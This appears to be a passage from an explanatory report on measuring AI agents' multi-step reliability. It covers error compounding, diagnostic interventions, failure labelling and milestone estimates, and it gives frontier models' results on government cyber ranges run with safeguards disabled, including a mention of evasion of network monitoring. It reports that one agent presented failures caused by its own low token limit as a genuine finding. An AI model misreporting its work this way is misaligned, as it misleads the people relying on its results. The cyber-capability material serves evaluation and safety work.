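The data-structure and chess experiments are more relevant to agents than the two-part questions, because the models in those experiments could write out every intermediate result and still failed. But the models were small, and the researchers had deliberately given them no practice at combining the skills. Developers of commercial agents have strong reasons to include such practice, and *T1*, for example, describes training on whole command-line tasks.

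The September study also includes a small test with tool calls. After training on 300 requests that needed one call each, the model did poorly on requests that needed several. After training on 300 requests with several calls, it did well on both kinds. However, the calls in these requests don't depend on each other. A typical request is for the weather in several cities, and the model writes all the calls in one reply. The test doesn't show whether training on single calls prepares an agent to use one result in the next call.

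Robots have to act over many steps, and the models that control them often can't write down intermediate results. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), the robot model Pi0.5 scored 83.3% on single skills but succeeded in only 15.8% of new tasks that combined them. A model with an 83.3% chance of success on each skill would complete ten in a row about 16% of the time, so the fewer skills the combined tasks require, the more strongly this result suggests that Pi0.5 has trouble combining them.

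### One answer or a long run

A model that can't combine two skills will fail any task that needs both, however short. An agent on a long run may join every pair of steps correctly and still fail because small errors add up or it loses track of the plan. Short chains of steps are therefore the best way to test whether a model can combine skills.

The chess procedure has only three parts and fits in one reply, so its length can't explain a score near zero. The long series of insertions, by contrast, repeat one skill up to 30 times and mainly test whether the model stays accurate. Mixing in deletions also requires the model to switch between skills, which makes that version a better test of combining them.

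Tool-calling agents' success rate on the two-step chains in *APIFlow-Bench* matched the product baseline, so the agents showed no sign of trouble combining two ordinary calls to an online service. Less familiar pairs of skills could still cause difficulty.

The same comparison would work for the sales agent. If two neighbouring steps each succeed 95% of the time, both should succeed together about 90% of the time. If the agent correctly matches orders and then subtracts refunds only 60% of the time, it has trouble joining those two steps, and a long record or an early stop can't explain the failures. If every neighbouring pair succeeds about 90% of the time, the 34-point shortfall must come from a problem that appears only over longer stretches of the job, such as forgetting the 10% rule before step 5.

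## Finding which cause is at work

If neighbouring pairs of steps succeed as often as expected but the success rate for the whole task is still well below the product baseline, several explanations remain. To choose between them, an evaluator can change one thing about the run, repeat the task many times and see whether the success rate changes.

### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator has one agent and one task that the agent usually fails.

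1. Run the whole task 50 times as it stands. Save the agent's record and working files before each step, and note how each run ends.
2. Use the saved files to test each step from the agent's own earlier outputs.
3. Make one change and run the whole task another 50 times. Then undo it and try the next. Start with the changes that give the agent the least help.
4. Try the changes in pairs.
5. Repeat the most important comparisons on new cases.

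| Change | What it tests | What a gain would show | What a gain would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the token allowance | Limits on length | Some runs ended for lack of room | That the agent uses a long context well |
| Forbid early finishing | Stopping too soon | The agent could do work that it was leaving undone | Why it stopped |
| Restart partway with a clean context and a handover note | Trouble with a long or misleading record | The agent works better from the note than from its old record | Whether the record's length, its mistakes or a reminder in the note mattered |
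| Correct earlier mistakes in the record and the files | Damage from those mistakes | The rest of the run goes better without them | That they misled the model, unless the gain exceeds what the corrections bring by themselves |
| Add an outside check after each step | Mistakes the agent doesn't notice | The agent can repair a mistake once it knows about it | That poor checking caused the shortfall, since checks also catch ordinary slips |
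| Supply the plan | Choosing and ordering steps | The agent can carry out a plan it didn't make | That it could make the plan itself |
| Start each step from the agent's own earlier outputs | Handovers between steps | Here the warning sign is a drop: the step is harder than with clean inputs | Which earlier step is at fault |

The drop in the last row can be large. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in a row. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier repairs.

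*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published example of the whole procedure. It tested small Qwen3 models in simple game worlds, where a program can always calculate the best move. The researchers tried three aids, alone and together: giving the model the next step of a perfect plan at each turn, giving it an accurate summary of the current state, and replacing its history with that summary.

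Most of the aids helped, but the most useful one depended on the game. Removing the history helped most when the model had to delete items from a list, but hurt when it had to find its way across a grid. It also helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a diagnosis from one task or model applies to another.

### Keeping the comparison fair

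Adding a message to a run might change what an agent does, whatever the message contains. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with a placebo. Their agent, which used the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find a value, take a series of other actions and then use the value. It succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failures, it had never found the value, so it could not have forgotten it, although the success rate alone might suggest a memory problem.

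From the transcripts, the researchers suspected that the agent was confusing two kinds of online service, so they gave it a hint explaining the difference. In matched runs, they instead sent a message of the same length with no useful information. The agent found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the uninformative message.

The same hint made the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash worse at finding the value, which it did in 79.1% of runs with the hint and 98.9% with the placebo. Its main problem was finishing the task after finding the value. It completed only 36.1% of the runs in which it had found the value, compared with 97.6% for the older model. An evaluator should repeat the diagnosis whenever the model changes.

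The evaluator also has to check that the agent acted on the change. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited the plan or an instruction at the suspected point of failure, then let the run continue from there. On one set of tasks, 57 of 99 of these tests were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't followed the new instruction. In one case, the researchers told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but it had no tool to do this and scrolled down one screen instead.

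A model can fail with a supplied plan because the plan itself is poor. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of about 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. Before concluding that planning isn't the problem, the evaluator should confirm that someone can complete the task by following the plan.

Restarting from a saved state can also change how a run goes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states several times each, with a fixed program in place of the model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, or in 20 when the simulated tools failed more often. The saved files left out the position of the random-number generator that determined when a tool would fail. The final results didn't change in this test, but they could in another. An evaluator can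 guard against this by including some runs in which the restart is the only change.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of success on each of 20 steps. The product baseline is then 67% (0.98^20), but the agent completes only 20% of its runs.

Suppose the agent has two problems that the evaluator doesn't know about. In half of its runs, it stops before the last step. In 40% of its runs, it loses track of one of the user's requirements during the second half of the run. The problems are independent, so the success rate is 67% × 50% × 60%, or 20%. Single steps that start from the agent's own outputs still succeed 98% of the time, so the handovers work. The table shows the true success rate of the whole task under each condition.

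| Change | Success rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | |
| More tokens | 20% | The agent wasn't running out |
| Plan supplied | 20% | It already chose the right steps |
| Mistakes in the first ten steps corrected | 25% | Only ten steps can still go wrong |
| Restart after step 10 with a note | 33% | The note repeats the requirement |
| Early finishing forbidden | 40% | The agent reaches the last step |
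| Outside check after each step | 41% | The check catches every lost requirement and half of the ordinary mistakes |
| Restart, and early finishing forbidden | 67% | Both problems are gone |
| Restart and outside check | 41% | Both changes fix the lost requirement |
| Early finishing forbidden, and outside check | 82% | Both problems are gone, and so are half of the ordinary mistakes |

Forbidding early finishing raises the success rate by 20 points and the restart raises it by 13, but together they raise it by 47. Out of 100 runs, about 67 contain no ordinary mistake. Of these, about 20 succeed, 20 fail only because the agent stops early, 13 fail only because it loses the requirement, and 13 have both problems. Each change alone fixes only the runs that have just the problem it addresses, while the 13 runs with both problems need both changes.

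The restart alone adds 13 points and the outside check alone adds 21, but using both still adds only 21 because the check already catches every lost requirement.

The gains aren't additive, so the order of testing affects how important each change seems. If the evaluator first forbids early finishing, that gains 20 points, and the restart then adds 27. In the opposite order, the restart gains 13 points and forbidding early finishing adds 33. One way to divide the credit is to average each change's gain over both orders, which gives the restart 20 points and the ban on early finishing 27. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this average, called the Shapley value, to divide the blame for a failure among the steps of a run.

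Correcting the mistakes in the first ten steps brings a gain of five points, even though earlier mistakes never misled this agent, because fewer steps remain that can spoil the run. The evaluator would need a gain clearly above five points to show that mistakes in the record mislead the model.

The outside check would raise even an agent with no unexplained shortfall from 67% to 82%, so the 21-point gain from the check doesn't measure how much of the shortfall came from poor checking.

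Some changes work only in combination. An agent that quits halfway may never reach its token limit, so raising the limit could seem useless until the harness also prevents quitting. This is a reason to test a few changes in pairs, even ones that had no effect alone.

### How many runs it takes

With 50 runs per condition, the margin of error is about 11 points for a measured rate of 20%, 14 points for a rate of 40%, and 18 points for the difference between them. The evaluator in the example would therefore easily detect the rise from 20% to 67%, but would often miss the smaller ones. They would detect the true rise from 20% to 33% only about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 170 runs per condition, and detecting the rise to 25% that often would take more than 1,300.

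Testing many changes also produces false alarms. If six changes all have no effect, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one will seem to help or hurt.

Shao and colleagues' study shows that a small test can mislead. In a pilot with five runs per condition, the agent found the value four times with the placebo and twice with no message, which made it look as if any message helped. In the main study, with 85 runs per condition, it found the value in 64.7% of runs with the placebo and 72.9% with no message.

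Using the same cases in every condition gets more information from a small sample. In the main study, the hint and the placebo led to different outcomes in 32 of 87 matched pairs. The hint did better in 29 of those 32, a split that would almost never happen by chance.

### Reading transcripts instead

The ten conditions in the worked example would take 500 runs. A very common method that needs fewer runs is to read the transcripts of failed ones and label each with a cause.

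HORIZON, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, does this for 1,995 failures among 3,132 runs. The tasks came from four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. A language model acted as the judge and sorted the failures into seven categories:

- Environment: the agent doesn't notice or handle a change in its surroundings, such as a page that failed to load.
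- Instruction: it misreads the request, or the request is unclear.
- False assumption: it makes up a missing fact.
- Planning error: it picks the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- Catastrophic forgetting: it ignores an earlier rule that is still in its context.
- History error accumulation: it builds on an earlier mistake.
- Memory limitation: it loses information that no longer fits in its context.

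Two people labelled the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84. The judge can therefore reproduce one person's labels well, but that person may be wrong about the causes.

Wang and colleagues report a shift towards planning and memory failures on longer tasks. But their charts divide the failures by domain and model rather than by task length, so readers can't see how large the shift is. The differences between domains are large, with planning errors making up 94.9% of failures on the robot tasks but 36.7% on the operating-system tasks.

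"History error accumulation" accounted for only 0.1% of the operating-system failures (about one run) and none elsewhere. Yet experiments that insert mistakes into a model's history show that such mistakes do harm. The labelling method may explain the difference, because the rule HORIZON uses for its published examples favours the cause nearest to the point where the run went wrong. A mistake made many steps earlier is therefore less likely to be labelled as the cause.

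### Why a label doesn't establish a cause

A judge who reads only failed runs can't tell whether the labelled behaviour is also common in successful ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that MAST, an earlier set of categories, includes failures to check work, which its creators often found in successful runs too. Even behaviour that is more common in failed runs may not cause the failure. A difficult task, for example, can produce both a long transcript and a wrong answer.

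Readers also disagree about where a run went wrong. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models tried to find the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766, and two of the three agreed on 346. The other 384 went to people for review. Human experts disagree as well. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), their first-round agreement, measured on a scale similar to HORIZON's, was 0.72 on which part of the system was responsible and 0.64 on which step was.

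*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, Who&When, on which the best automated method picked the same step as the experts in only 14.2% of failures. The experts' answers may partly explain the low score. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and considered the experts' answer uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several attempts within one run, each with its own mistakes. GPT-5 matched the experts' answer in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

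An evaluator can test whether a suspected step caused the failure by correcting it and rerunning everything after it, as *CausalFlow* (2026) does. Since the second attempt may succeed by luck, the evaluator should compare the result with runs that restart at the same step without a correction. Shah uses such restarts to measure how much the outcome varies when the agent decides again.

Transcripts are still a good source of ideas about what to test. The hint that helped Gemini 2.5 Flash came from reading a failed run. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs of three older models by hand and found that the models often guessed how a database was organised instead of looking. An evaluator who saw the sales agent do this could test whether its reports improve when it has to inspect the tables first.

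### Common misreadings

A failure late in a run isn't necessarily a context problem. If an agent has a 98% chance of success on each of 20 steps, however long its record gets, 45% of its failures will still begin in the second half. The step where a failure becomes visible also isn't necessarily the one that did most to cause it, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes. If the sales agent's chart is wrong at step 6, the filter may have been left out at step 2.

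A gain from a better harness also doesn't prove that the agent wasn't trying. The new harness may include better tools, a different way of summarising the record and an extra check, all of which could help an agent that was already trying hard.

A change that brings no gain doesn't rule out the problem it was meant to fix. An agent may have lost track of its work and also lack the skill to finish it, in which case a perfect handover note won't be enough. *Beyond Memory* (2026) gave agents an explicit account of the current state. On tasks that involved operating software, this worked better than the alternatives, but success rates stayed between 36% and 41%. This was partly because the agents also had to use the tools reliably and in the right order.

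Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each repair the same failed run, so the first change that works may not reveal the only cause. In the worked example, an evaluator who stopped after the outside check would have doubled the success rate to 41% but missed that the agent still quits early in half of its runs.

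## What the gap says about an agent's real capability

A finance director and a safety team would both say they are asking about the sales agent's capability, but the director wants to know whether it can work unsupervised, while the safety team wants to know what the model behind it could do if someone else used it. Success rates of 95% on each step and 40% on the whole report therefore mean different things to them.

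### Alone, improved or supervised

The agent's deployed performance is the easiest thing to establish. It delivers a correct report 40% of the time in the product's own harness with nobody helping, and learning why it fails doesn't change that figure.

The model's potential performance with better elicitation is harder to establish. The 40% is only a lower bound, since another harness might work better. Performance could even exceed the 74% product baseline, because an outside check can raise an agent above its baseline.

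A person can also chain the steps. Suppose an employee gives the agent one step at a time and passes each result to the next. If each step goes as well as it did in its test, the report will be right about 74% of the time even if the employee checks nothing. If the employee spots half of the mistakes and has the agent redo those steps once, success rises to about 85%. If the employee spots every mistake, success rises to 98.5%.

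| Question | Best evidence | Answer for the sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do as deployed? | Full runs in the product's harness | 40% |
| What could the model do with better elicitation? | Full runs with the most helpful changes found so far | At least 40%, with no known ceiling |
| What could a person achieve by chaining the steps? | Trials with people in charge, or the step rates as a rough guide | 74% without checks, up to 98.5% with them |

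The director therefore has good reason not to let the agent run alone, but it may still be a useful assistant. The gap is little reassurance to the safety team, because a skilled user doing a harmful job could supply the planning and checking that the agent lacks.

### What tests of the parts can prove

If every successful run has to include a certain step, an agent can't finish the task more often than it completes that step. An agent that fails the step in all 30 of 30 attempts probably has a success rate below 10% on it. If so, its success rate on the whole task in the same set-up is also below 10%, however good it is at everything else.

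Success on every part of a task is much weaker evidence about the whole than failure on one. A model that can't pass all the component tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* probably can't do the whole task, but a model that passes them all may still be unable to do it.

Simple arithmetic shows how weak the guarantee is. Suppose each step is exactly as hard in the full task as in its own test, but the failures may be related in any way. Then

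1 − (sum of the steps' failure rates) ≤ whole-task success ≤ lowest success rate of any step

The left side covers the worst case, in which each failure spoils a different run, and the right side covers the best case, in which the failures fall in the same few runs. For the sales agent, these limits are 70% and 95%. Its actual success rate of 40% is well below the lower limit, so no pattern of related failures can explain the shortfall.

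If an agent passes each of 20 component tests 95% of the time, its success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, even if chaining the steps makes none of them harder.

A failed component test can also mislead. The step may not be necessary, as in *APIFlow-Bench*, where agents often reached the goal of a 20-step chain without performing every step. The agent may also have failed because it had too few tokens. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six security tasks that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Once the testers removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. An evaluator who saw only the capped results might have concluded that the model lacked a skill.

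### Milestone estimates

When an agent almost never finishes a task, an evaluator can learn very little from full runs. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this in 2024. They divided a task into milestones, started the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measured how often it reached the next. They then multiplied the results:

chance of the whole task = chance of milestone 1 × chance of milestone 2 given 1 × chance of milestone 3 given 1 and 2, and so on

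This formula differs from the product baseline, which assumes that the steps are independent. It is exact if every successful run passes through the milestones in order and each test starts from a fair sample of states that the agent reached itself.

Testing each stage separately makes rare successes much easier to measure. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent completes each 5% of the time, so it completes the whole task 0.25% of the time. In 100 full runs, there is a 78% chance of seeing no successes. Testing each stage 100 times would produce about five successes per stage, and the typical error in the estimated whole-task rate would fall from 0.5 percentage points to 0.16. This takes about the same amount of compute, because each test covers only half of the task.

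Other researchers later compared milestone estimates with real success rates on ten small tasks, running every milestone and every full task 100 times with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The estimates fitted well on nine of the ten tasks when a full run counted as a success only if the agent hit every milestone in order. They were usually too low when only the final answer counted, and on seven tasks the real rate lay outside the margin of error.

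The estimates were too low because agents often found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. For example, an agent can fix several bugs in a program in any order, so milestones that impose one order leave out many valid solutions. Both models are old, but this bias comes from the structure of the task and would affect newer models too.

The choice of starting state can make the estimate too low or too high. On one of the ten tasks, the agent passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 trials, and its solutions were poor. The whole-task estimate was 0.1% when the second stage started from those solutions and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. The measured success rate was 1% when the milestones had to be passed in order and 3% when only the final answer counted. Either estimate would be misleading if reported without the starting state.

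Phuong's team used another method for agents that never got past a milestone. The agent proposed several next actions, and an expert chose the first one likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert had to go, the more help the agent had received. The team converted the total amount of help into a probability that the agent would succeed without it.

Converting measured help into a probability of success fails for long tasks. Each choice at least halves the estimated probability, even if the model's top suggestion was right, so a model that needed no help on any of 20 actions would get an estimate of about one in a million. In the later comparison, these estimates were almost unrelated to how often agents succeeded. Measured help is still useful for judging what a person and an agent can do together, but it is of little use for judging what the agent can do alone.

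### How quickly one gap closed

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can safely see how far an agent gets in an attack. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, built one called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps in a fixed sequence, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps completed | Full runs completed |
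|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models (mid-2026) | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The figures for 10 million tokens come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models. In that study, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Users need no technical skill to raise the limit, and a full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore have underestimated what almost any user could get from the model.

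Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a 73% success rate for the model on separate expert-level tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

The 73% success rate comes from separate expert tasks, not from the steps of the range. If each of the 32 steps had a 73% chance of success, an agent would finish about one run in 24,000. Finishing three runs in ten takes a success rate of about 96% on a typical step, so most steps in the range must be much easier than the expert tasks. These results can't show whether Mythos Preview had an unexplained shortfall, because the Institute didn't publish success rates for each of the 32 steps tested on its own.

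A model can do well on separate tasks and still be unreliable over a full run. Mythos Preview solved all six of the eight-hour tasks every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, but a newer version of the model finished the range in only 6 of 10 attempts. The older version had finished 3 of 10, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, gives clearer evidence of progress. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

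A failed full run can reveal little about how well an agent handles the individual steps. On Cooling Tower, the older version got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the test couldn't show whether it had the skills for that stage.

Average progress can be misleading too. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes three runs that completed all 32, so the other seven averaged only about 18. Some steps also take much longer than others. The best run in the earlier comparison of seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that the researchers then estimated a human expert would need for all 32.

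By summer, more models could finish the range. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported with the Institute that four closed models had finished it, followed by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on separate tasks, but on the range it kept pace only up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

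The Institute says it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a skill for the next step or because it can't keep up a long plan. Testers could help separate these causes with a milestone test that starts GLM-5.2 at step 12, with every earlier step done correctly. If the model still fails, the step itself is probably too hard. If it succeeds, the trouble lies in carrying out the long series of steps before it.

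### A harder test, passed every time

The Last Ones is a range with a planted route for an attacker to find. The AI Security Institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

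Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically taking 15.4 hours and costing $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, typically taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate below about 78% in that set-up. The agents also built and repaired their own tools, which the Institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

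Separate tests gave little sign of such a large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular tested both models on its own short challenges, which are not steps of Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on network attacks and Sol scored 94%. On finding and exploiting software flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 85%. When two models both score near the maximum on short tasks, only longer or harder tasks can show how far apart they are.

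Zero Energy also shows why it matters what a test measures. The Institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not how they behave in the public product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

A security team that monitors its network could make evasion a necessary skill for an agent. Weak evasion doesn't hinder an agent on an unmonitored network, but it might make the agent fail the whole task on a defended one. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

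A full run tests only the task the evaluator built. Finishing Zero Energy is strong evidence that the models can chain many difficult steps, but only partial evidence that they could successfully attack a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

### Whole jobs at Epoch

Models look less impressive on office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested them on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. It judged the results by the standards it applies to employees.

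In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so meeting 65% of them doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to doing the job. The cyber range has the same problem, because 69% of its steps make up less than half of the work.

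One failure closely resembles the sales agent's. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The agent could run the experiment and write up the results, but it didn't notice that its own token limit had caused the failures.

In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work requiring judgement. This may partly explain why agents can finish a difficult cyber range but not a planning document. An agent attacking a network can check whether an action worked by trying to use the access it has gained, but an agent writing a planning document has no comparable way to check whether a chart is too cluttered.

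Newer models have not met Epoch's standard either. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met it, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

These results also leave out some progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops each task once agents master it will keep showing failure on the tasks that remain. People who use agents benefit from every step they can hand over, even if no agent can do a whole job.

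On freelance projects, too, agents rarely succeed but are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index counts a project as automated only if human judges consider the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index first appeared, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The new tests also used a stronger harness, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the models.

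### Judging by full runs or by the parts

One view is that only full runs should count. They include the handovers, planning and checking, and they don't depend on anyone's list of steps, so an agent can take any route. The Epoch results support this view, since a manager who knew only that an agent met 65% of the requirements might wrongly expect to use much of its work without changes.

The main objection is that full runs can give very little warning. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, every model scored zero on The Last Ones by this measure, while average progress at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8. Two months after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview finished the range. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A safety team that waited for the first complete run would have had almost no time to prepare.

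The alternative is to judge by the parts and add a margin for possible gains from better elicitation or the next model. For instance, a team could treat a dangerous task as within reach once a model can sometimes do every necessary part, even if it has never done the whole task. This accounts for people who chain the steps themselves. It will also raise false alarms, because some models that pass every part will never complete the whole task.

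Nobody knows how large the margin should be. Increasing the token budget tenfold improved results on the cyber range by up to 59%. Changing the harness more than quadrupled GPT-5.6 Sol's successes on the finance tasks in *SkillHorizon*. The improvement depends on the model, the task and how good the original set-up was, so a margin taken from one test could be far too small or too large for another.

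The choice of test should depend on which mistake would do more harm. A company deciding whether to let an agent work alone should go by full runs on its own tasks, because overestimating the agent would fill its files with wrong reports. For a developer or regulator assessing a dangerous ability, underestimating it is the greater risk. They should use tests of the parts as an early warning and, once the model seems able to do the parts, run the full task with the strongest elicitation they can manage. If the model fails even then, the best evidence that the danger is still remote is a necessary step it can't do despite a generous budget and repeated attempts to help it.

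### What a capability report should state

A reader can answer these different questions only if the evaluator publishes more than one score. A useful report on an agent would include:

- The success rate for each step, with the number of trials and whether the inputs were correct ones or the agent's own earlier outputs.
- The whole-task success rate, with the requirements for success and the margin of error.
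- The harness, including its tools, its instructions, the model's reasoning setting and any safeguards that the evaluator switched off.
- The budget for each run in tokens, time and money.
- The number of runs started, the number completed and how the others ended. "Every completed run" means less if many runs never finished.
- The interventions tried, including the ones that made no difference, and how much help each gave the agent.

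The AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of success on security tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes. This estimate assumes that the tasks resemble the institute's own test tasks and that the model runs in the same set-up, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute also warns that the token limit and its simple harness make models look weaker than they are.

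If the sales agent had a budget of two million tokens per run, the summary might read: "In the company's standard harness, with two million tokens per run, the agent produced a correct October report in 40 of 100 runs, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. Given correct inputs, it completed each of the six steps in 95 of 100 trials. All runs used October's data, so results for other months may differ. The evaluators have not yet tried changing the harness or instructions, so 40% is not an estimate of the best the model can do."
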